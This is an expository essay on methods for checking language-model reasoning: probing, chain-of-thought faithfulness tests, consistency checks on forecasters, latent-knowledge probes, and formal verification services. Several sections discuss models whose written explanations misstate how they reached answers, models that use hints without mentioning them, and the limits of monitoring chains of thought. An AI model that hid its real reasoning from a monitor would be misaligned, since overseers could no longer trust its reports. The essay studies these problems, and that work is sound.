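In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the size of the sum, while others computed that it ends in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

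That description is a correct proof that the sum is 95, so a checker would pass every step, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the network. However, the model wrote it after answering, as an explanation. A model that writes out the school method before answering may actually use it, since the written digits are then available when it produces the answer. Jia and Mu consider this kind of tracing inside the network more conclusive than tests of behaviour, but note that it takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples.

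Probing takes less computation. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as the final answer, from the numbers inside the network. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions a 2026 probing study in which models settled on an answer early but went on writing reasoning. If so, most of the text a checker examines might no longer affect the answer. But a successful prediction does not prove that the model had already settled, because an answer can be predictable while later reasoning could still change it.

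A probe can also learn to detect a task's format instead of the kind of reasoning it calls for. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the model Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation differently. They trained a probe on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, using 250 questions of each kind. The probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

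Each kind of question came from a different dataset, however, with its own wording and layout. Questions about the best explanation had two options, while the others had four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove whatever the dataset, number of options and response length could predict. The probe's accuracy then fell to 33.5%, about chance.

They conclude that the probe had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because datasets and kinds of reasoning match one to one in their sample. Removing all information about the dataset therefore also removes any information the network has about the kind of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100% score is not evidence that the probe detected the kind of reasoning. A better test would use questions that share a format and have similar wording but require different kinds of reasoning.

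Sahoo and colleagues also tried to push the network's state from one kind of reasoning toward another. Five of 20 random pushes worked at least as well as the targeted one. This result does not support the idea that the model has separate modes of reasoning, but 20 comparisons are too few to rule it out.

Jia and Mu had a similar problem with their own probes, which predicted whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an inserted error. The probe was 99.9% accurate with labels from simple keyword rules. When a language model assigned the labels, accuracy fell to 75.0% on the same internal data, because the keyword labels had partly reflected the type of inserted error. Changing the network's state in the direction the probe had found mostly failed to change the model's behaviour, so the probes could predict behaviour without identifying its cause.

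### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words. An ordinary language model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, into a word or part of one, and takes that as its next input. In Coconut, a design Hao and colleagues described in 2024, the model can instead take the vector itself as its next input, several times in a row, before it goes back to producing words. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which a single written step normally cannot.

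These steps produce no text for a translator to translate. A probe might recover some information from the vectors, such as an intermediate number, but the vectors are not divided into premises and a conclusion. Someone would also have to show that the probe had read them correctly.

A checker can still test an argument that the model writes afterwards. This may be enough for a mathematical theorem, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it. It is much less useful when the model chooses between two job applicants, since the argument might be valid but unconnected to the vectors that determined the choice. Coconut thus has the same problem as ordinary models that leave steps unwritten, and experimenters also have less text to cut or alter.

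### Tasks that are too hard without writing

The hints in Young's experiment are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argues that omissions are much less likely when a model cannot do the task without writing. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this with clues of varying difficulty.

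METR used math problems with whole-number answers, all of which the model had failed in ten out of ten attempts. If the model solved one after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. For each of 131 clues, METR estimated the probability that the model assigned to the clue's correct solution without writing anything first. If this was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

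Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B produced 21,272 chains with clues of that kind. Only three plausibly left out both any mention of the clue and the steps the model used to work it out. This is strong evidence, but the standard is lenient, since METR would accept a chain that attributes the numbers to a dream as long as it contains the calculation. Under the stricter standard that a model must admit to using the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

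METR also asked another model, o3, to judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem, the chain and the answer but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used one, including nearly all those with easy clues, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Even with these good rates, most flags would be wrong if clue use were rare. If models used a clue in 100 of 10,000 solutions, o3 would flag about 99 of those and about 376 of the other 9,900, so roughly four out of five flags would be false alarms.

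A logical checker might do well on these chains too. The calculation 54 + 4,002 = 4,056 passes, but it is unrelated to the mathematics problem, so the final answer does not follow. To make it follow, the checker would have to add the premise that the clue gives the answer, which would expose the clue to anyone who reads the premises. The bicycle chain has no such gap, because that problem is easy enough for the model to construct a real proof once it has the answer, while the problems METR chose were too hard for the model to do this.

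METR's result may not carry over to a model that decides for itself whether to rely on something in its prompt. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them use clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this prompt may also have made them mention clues more often. METR also kept only clues that the models could reliably solve.

The results from 2026 mostly agree with METR. Jia and Mu found that the written reasoning affected the answer more on tasks the model found hard, as expected if the model needed to write to solve them. But even on Big-Bench Hard, 59% of the answers stayed the same despite the inserted error, so a model is more likely to depend on its text when a task is hard, but does not always do so. Models could use Young's hints without writing out any working, so the omissions in that experiment do not contradict METR's claim.

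Jia and Mu are more pessimistic about monitoring. They argue that the text is useless for monitoring on easy tasks because the model ignores what it writes, and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The first claim is too strong, because o3 detected nearly all uses of easy clues from the text. The second does not apply to a checker that reads the chain before anyone acts on the answer.

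A more serious limit is that a task may require written reasoning from one model but not from a better one. Lanham and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their chains of thought. A future model might count the 54 characters without writing anything. METR tested three models from 2025, so the experiment has to be repeated for each new model, and the result may hold for fewer tasks.

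### Checking steps against what the model used

For questions that come with a set of facts, *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines a logical check with a test of what influenced the model. The system translates the facts and each step of the model's chain of thought into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step, using counterfactual attribution, a method that examines how the model's output would have differed if the facts had been different. An SMT solver and a language-model judge together test whether each step has support.

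The system gives each step three scores. Groundedness measures whether all the supplied facts together support the step. Validity measures whether the facts the model relied on support the step, which is not the term's usual meaning in logic. Utility measures whether the step helps reach the final answer. The system combines these scores into one faithfulness score.

For example, suppose a model is given the facts that every ferry to the island carries cars, that the *Maren* is a ferry to the island, and that the *Maren* is a large ship. The model writes that the *Maren* carries cars. The first two facts entail this, so the step is grounded. Now suppose that removing the rule about ferries does not change what the model writes, but removing the fact about the ship's size does. The model then seems to have used the ship's size to reach its conclusion. The ship's size and route do not entail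 that it carries cars, so the step scores badly on validity, although an ordinary checker would have passed it.

If a solver does all the testing, any step that passes on validity also passes on groundedness, because a step entailed by the facts the model relied on is also entailed by the full set of facts. NSF-CoT can break this rule, since a language-model judge may change its verdict when given more facts.

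Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently outperformed mediation analysis, tests that perturb the text, and monitoring of the model's behaviour on three sets of questions (OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA), and that it identified unfaithful steps that harmed the model's final decision. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because they need a standard for which steps are faithful, and nobody can observe faithfulness directly.

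Attribution can also miss a fact that the model used if the model has a backup source for it. For example, removing the supplied fact that fish have gills will probably change nothing, because the model knows this from training. The system may then report that the model did not rely on the supplied fact, even if it did. Attribution also covers only the facts included in the analysis, so it would detect a professor's hint only if the hint was one of them. The steps must still be translated into logical statements, and a mistranslation can make the scores wrong.

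In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare what a step logically needs with what the model depends on, but they look at earlier steps of the chain instead of supplied facts. For each step, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, entails it. They then measure how much the model's prediction of the step depends on that set and how much on the rest of the chain.

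Suppose a model gives a step a probability of 0.1 when it has only the question, 0.4 when it also has the earlier steps that the step needs, and 0.8 when it has the whole chain so far. Measured in bits, the total dependence on earlier text divides into two parts:

$$\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.1} = \log_2\frac{0.4}{0.1} + \log_2\frac{0.8}{0.4}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3 = 2 + 1.$$

Two bits come from steps that support the new step, and one bit comes from text that the new step does not logically need. Liu and colleagues count that one bit, a third of the dependence in this example, as unfaithful. They also measure how much of the total goes to steps that never contribute to the answer.

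On mathematical problems and questions that require several facts, models were less certain of their answers when this unfaithful share was higher at the answer. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so measuring it cannot replace checking the reasoning. Some of the extra dependence may be harmless. For example, if an earlier step calls the price $p$, the model is more likely to write $p$ again, even when the new step does not logically need the earlier one.

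The measure also takes the whole question as given, including any hint in it. If the model in the bicycle example copied £22 from the professor, its answer would depend very little on the steps it had written. The measure would have hardly any dependence to classify as faithful or unfaithful, and it would not detect the hint.

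## Consistency checks that need no written reasoning

In the bicycle example, the model answered £26 to the plain question and £22 when the prompt also contained a professor's opinion. Five hours have only one price, so at least one answer is wrong, which is clear without reading either chain of thought. Consistency checks use the same idea by putting related questions to a model, usually in separate sessions, and comparing the answers. This method applies whether the model wrote down all its reasoning, left some out or, like Coconut, did part of it in vectors.

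In most of these checks, the model is asked for probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. The author's confidence levels in the preface paradox are coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts against ten rules that coherent forecasts obey. The table shows five of the rules, each with invented forecasts that break it.

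| Rule | Requirement | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 1 | Rain on Saturday 0.60, no rain 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | "Will it rain on Saturday?" 0.60, "Will Saturday have any rain?" 0.45 |
| Consequence | If A entails B, A is at most as likely as B | At least 10 mm of rain 0.70, any rain 0.60 |
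| Conjunction | "A and B" is at most as likely as either, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Rain 0.60, match cancelled 0.70, both 0.20 (the minimum is 0.30) |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Rain 0.60, cancelled if it rains 0.50, both 0.40 (should be 0.30) |

The lower limit for a conjunction is Adams's result about uncertainty in another form.

### The betting argument

The usual argument for these rules treats a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Suppose a model gives 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain. A trader sells one ticket of each kind at those prices:

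| Trade | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the ticket on rain for £0.60 | 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Sell the ticket on no rain for £0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 |
| Total | +£0.10 | +£0.10 |

The trader gains £0.10 in either case, for a stake of £1 on each ticket. If the two prices had added up to £0.90, the trader would have bought both tickets instead. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

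As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, a trader can make any guaranteed profit as large as desired by multiplying the stakes. To compare models, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore limit the total stake to 1 and compute the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \left( M_i(\omega) - p_i \right).$$

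Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells. $M_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the trader's best choice is to put half the stake on each ticket, which guarantees 0.05. This is also the smallest $\delta$ for which moving each forecast by at most $\delta$ can make the forecasts coherent, in this case to 0.55 and 0.45.

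### Checking models when nobody knows the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for tasks in which people cannot judge single answers. One test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than humans. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the program's evaluation should not change. Across 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Large errors could still decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move the program recommended.

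They also put 380 forecasting questions, in a total of 1,220 versions, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records that can move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
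| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A if B) × P(B) equal P(B if A) × P(A), since both are the probability of A and B together. Fluri and colleagues conclude from the last row that more involved checks could continue to expose errors as models improve. They scored violations by the square root of the difference between the two products, which makes the row look more striking than it is. A difference of 0.04 was enough to count as a strong violation, whereas the two probabilities in a negation pair had to add up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.2.

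Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when the experimenters made the suspect's criminal record worse.

### Consistency and accuracy in forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested whether a forecaster's consistency can predict its accuracy, which would help in judging forecasts whose outcomes won't be known for years. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, all about events after the tested models' training data ended. They generated related questions from these and put each one separately to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

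Their main measure is again a guaranteed profit, but against a market that prices bets logarithmically. If a model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the violation is

$$-2 \ln\left( \sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q} \right).$$

This is 0 when $p + q = 1$. The pair 0.50 and 0.60 scores about 0.010, and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.057, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.10. The second pair scores worse because an error of that size matters more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

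A set of answers failed if it scored 0.01 or more, so the rain forecasts would narrowly fail. On the platform questions, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of paraphrase checks, 41% of conditional-probability checks and 24% of conjunction checks.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Across forecasters, the correlation between the average violation and the Brier score was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the conditional-probability rule alone, it was 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be more accurate.

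Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, which is not much lower. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The 0.92 for conditional probability is probably partly due to chance, because there were so few forecasters and ten rules to choose from.

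### Results on newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including several from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The four ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and each question went to a separate session. In one particularly incoherent case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability for the two together was 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

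The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means at least one of the 14 forecasts has to move by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, had the same effect. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query nearly eliminated the incoherence. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency measures. Those measures compare a model's probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, and the model may have considered those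 outcomes together.

Strong models still give inconsistent forecasts on more varied questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and used questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about elections, sport, the economy and other subjects. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the mean squared deviation of the model's totals from 1 was 0.047, equivalent to every total being off by about 0.22.

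Part of the cause may be the way models learn, as *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues. To illustrate the argument, suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, but 60% of formal writers assert it and only 40% of informal writers do. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one. Both numbers are correct predictions of what such a writer would say. But a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so a trader can buy a bet on it at 0.40 and sell the same bet at 0.60. Training on more text of the same kind would not close the gap.

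### Coherent answers can all be wrong

Agreement between answers does not establish that any of them is true, for the same reason that consistent statements need not be entailed by anything. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. A forecaster who gives every coin toss a 0.50 probability of heads is also coherent, and is right as well.

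Some models pass these checks because they are nearly certain of everything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used two-part questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Knowing who the director is makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. When Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking stated its confidence in words, that confidence fell in only 4.9% of cases, but nearly all the stated values were extreme, which left little room for a violation. When the researchers measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, it fell in 31% of cases, though some of those falls must be noise because 16 answers give only a rough estimate.

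Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, gets GPT-4o-mini's answers and adjusts them to remove the trader's profit. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

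Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that developers should train for consistency, because ordinary training evaluates each output separately. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions and penalized it for the profit a trader could make. The median profit on negation pairs was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model answered questions that needed a chain of inferences no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that training had gone wrong in two ways. The model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

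He then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements whose truth he knew. Eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the trader. The penalty helped, but it requires some known answers, which consistency checks were meant to do without. Training for accuracy alone has mixed effects on coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast. This reduced the trader's profit on Paleka's checks by 15% overall and by 75% on conjunctions, but made consistency on negation worse.

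### Which answer is wrong, and which questions to ask

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the forecasts are incoherent. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. Changing to that pair improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast wrong.

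The change reduces the pair's total squared error whatever the outcome. If the candidate loses, for example, the total falls from $0.40^2 + 0.50^2 = 0.41$ to $2 \times 0.45^2 = 0.405$. Dragonevskiy gives a general version of this result. But the guaranteed gain is small, and the forecast that a user cares about can still get worse.

Written reasoning can help locate the mistake. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. They then trained a model on past questions to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning GPT-5.1 had written for each. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

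Another difficulty is the number of possible comparisons. A set of 1,000 questions contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. In the stock experiment, four ranges on one day give 14 events, but four days give 256 possible outcomes and about $10^{77}$ events, so Andrews and Sarkar could test only a selection. Checking a whole set of probabilities for coherence is also NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. A limited set of checks therefore leaves most possible contradictions untested.

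The questions must also be related in the way the tester assumes, a problem similar to translation faithfulness. One paraphrase pair from Fluri and colleagues asks whether a share of banana exports will fall below 50% "by 2035" and whether it will do so "before 2035". Someone who takes "by 2035" to include that year could reasonably give the first a slightly higher probability. Language models now write most of these related questions. Yuan and colleagues inspected 150 groups that a language-model judge had approved and found no errors, so the problem seems manageable for simple relations.

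### Looking for consistency inside the model

A model might represent the truth internally even when it writes something false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to find such a representation using only its logical properties. The method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one answering "Yes" ($x^+$) and one answering "No" ($x^-$). It records the model's internal state for each text, then subtracts the average state of all texts with the same answer, to remove the difference caused by the word "Yes" or "No". A probe then turns each state into a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text is true.

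Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Training adjusts it to minimize the following loss, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \left[ p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right) \right]^2 + \min\left\{ p(x^+),\, p(x^-) \right\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when one of the numbers is close to 0. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

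Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. A probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this promising result comes from a single model.

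Reversing every answer a probe gives leaves its loss unchanged, so the loss cannot be used to determine which answer means true. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe with its answers as given and reversed, and kept the better result. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the two conditions, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so.

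The proof is short. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has some arbitrary property, such as an even number of words, and 0 if it does not. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The two numbers always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" exactly when the question has an even number of words.

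Their second theorem is that one can change any probe's answers arbitrarily without changing its loss. This is because exchanging $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ for any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to those questions but leaves both terms of the loss the same. For example, if the probe gave 0.9 and 0.2, the exchange lowers its average for "Yes" from 0.85 to 0.15.

These theorems cover all possible probes, while Burns and colleagues used simple linear ones, which can detect only features that the network represents in a suitable form. The method could therefore still work if truth were the most prominent such feature. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues count against this, since the probes often found features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the criticism and changes how the method normalizes internal states to remove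 prominent but irrelevant features. That may help when such features are easy to separate, but the loss still does not favour truth. Dragonevskiy's model with extreme, mutually consistent and false probabilities would also satisfy it.

### Compared with checking the steps

Asking the bicycle question with and without the professor's opinion reveals an influence that a step checker misses, even if the model hides its reasoning or writes none. However, the tester has to think of removing the opinion, because varying only the wording of the question would not reveal that influence.

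A step checker can show which of the two prices is right by accepting the chain for £22 and finding the fault in one for £26. Comparing the prices cannot show this, and if the model had answered £26 every time, comparing its answers would not have revealed the error.

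## Formal checking in business and in mathematics

Software can catch errors that a model makes consistently, if someone has written down the rule that determines the correct answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. It made the service generally available in August 2025, after a preview for selected customers.

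### From a policy document to a verdict

The customer first uploads a document that sets out the rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses a mortgage approval policy as its example. The service turns the document into variables, such as the down payment and credit score, and rules that relate them, such as the thresholds an applicant must meet. For variables that are neither numbers nor true-or-false, the service lists the possible values, such as "insured" and "conventional" for the type of mortgage.

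The customer then tests the rules. The service generates scenarios from them, and the customer marks each one as possible or impossible. If the service allows a scenario that the bank would never accept, a rule is wrong or missing. The customer can also write sample questions and answers, each with the verdict it should get, and rerun them whenever the policy changes.

An earlier walk-through, AWS's *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks*, shows how the service handles an answer. A part-time employee asks about eligibility for paid leave, and the model answers yes. The policy reserves this leave for full-time staff. In simplified form, the solver receives one rule and two values taken from the conversation:

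$$\text{eligible} \to \text{full-time}, \qquad \text{full-time} = \text{false}, \qquad \text{eligible} = \text{true}.$$

These cannot all be true, so the verdict is "invalid". The service also returns the rules and values it used and suggests changes that would make the answer valid.

The three verdicts in the 2025 release correspond to the two solver queries described earlier. The examples in the table assume an invented policy that grants leave to full-time staff with at least a year's service, and to nobody else.

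| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts entail the answer | A part-time employee is told "no" |
| Invalid | They contradict the answer | A part-time employee is told "yes" |
| Satisfiable | They do neither | A full-time employee who has not mentioned length of service is told "yes" |

"Invalid" is a stronger verdict here than in logic, where the argument for the third answer would also be invalid because the stated facts do not entail it. The preview used different verdicts (valid, invalid and "no data"), and a valid answer could come with a list of the assumptions it needed.

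The service translates the policy once, and experts can review the result before anyone relies on it. VeriCoT, by contrast, had to build a new vocabulary for every chain of thought. But the service still has to translate each new question and answer, normally without human review, using a written description of each variable. In the walk-through, the policy defines full-time work as more than 20 hours a week. AWS advises adding to the description that the variable is true if the user says "full-time" and false if the user says "part-time". This helps with ordinary speech, but it would misclassify someone who works 25 hours a week and calls that part-time, and the solver would then confirm a wrong refusal.

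AWS's sample code sends the service a question and an answer, but no chain of thought, so the service checks whether the answer agrees with the policy, not how the model arrived at it. Telling the part-time employee "no" would pass even if the model had confused this policy with another employer's.

### Three claims of 99%

AWS claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its blog post and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in the shorter product notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Bayless, Kiesl-Reiter and their co-authors claim more than 99% soundness for a research system in a 2025 paper. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, describes Amazon's service as an implementation of the method of Bayless and colleagues.

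Verification accuracy, accuracy at detecting correct responses, and soundness are different measures. Verification accuracy would normally be the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy at detecting correct responses could mean the share of correct answers that the service confirms, or the share of confirmed answers that are correct. A sound checker rarely passes an answer that does not follow from the policy. It can still fail to confirm most correct answers, since even a checker that never passed anything would be perfectly sound.

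The two AWS announcements do not define accuracy or describe the test data, and "up to" means 99% is the best result rather than a typical one. Neither cites an independent evaluation. The blog post quotes an executive at the consulting firm PwC praising the service, but PwC was AWS's partner for the launch.

### What 99% can leave out

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a checker passes 1% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

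| | Passed | Not passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 322 | 678 | 1,000 |

The checker stops 99% of the wrong answers, and 99.4% of the answers it passes are right. Its seller could truthfully advertise either figure. But it passes only 40% of the right answers. If passing a right answer and withholding approval from a wrong one both count as correct verdicts, the checker is correct on 518 of 1,000 answers.

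A pass is very informative in this example, but a failed check only lowers the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 71% (480 out of 678). A company that blocked every unconfirmed answer would mostly block correct ones. If it sent them to its staff instead, they would have 678 answers to read rather than 1,000, a useful saving but much smaller than one might expect from the "99%" figure.

How reliable a pass is also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same checker would pass 9 wrong answers and 40 right ones, so 18% of the answers it passed would be wrong.

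Another option is to have the model rewrite answers that fail. AWS describes a system for electricity companies, developed with PwC, that does this whenever the verdict is "invalid" or "satisfiable". Specific feedback should turn many bad answers into good ones. However, each attempt also gives an error another chance to get through. If a model rewrote an answer ten times and got it wrong every time, and each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass with probability

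$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematical definitions play much the same role as a company's rules. Proof assistants can check arguments from these definitions that are far longer than arguments from a leave policy. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and each family can include a principal result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

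Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which is about 156 results if each family has one main result. The share of manuscripts with a Lean proof may differ, because a manuscript may present only a consequence of a formalized result, and the step to that consequence may be unchecked. In August, OpenAI had published ten results by one of its models, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Formalization has therefore not kept up with the number of results.

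OpenAI warns that some of the unformalized results could have errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

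Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. A later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts.

Outside mathematicians have so far examined only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan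 the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group warned that its involvement does not validate the results.

Few errors have been found relative to the size of the release. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about manuscripts that nobody has read closely. The manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

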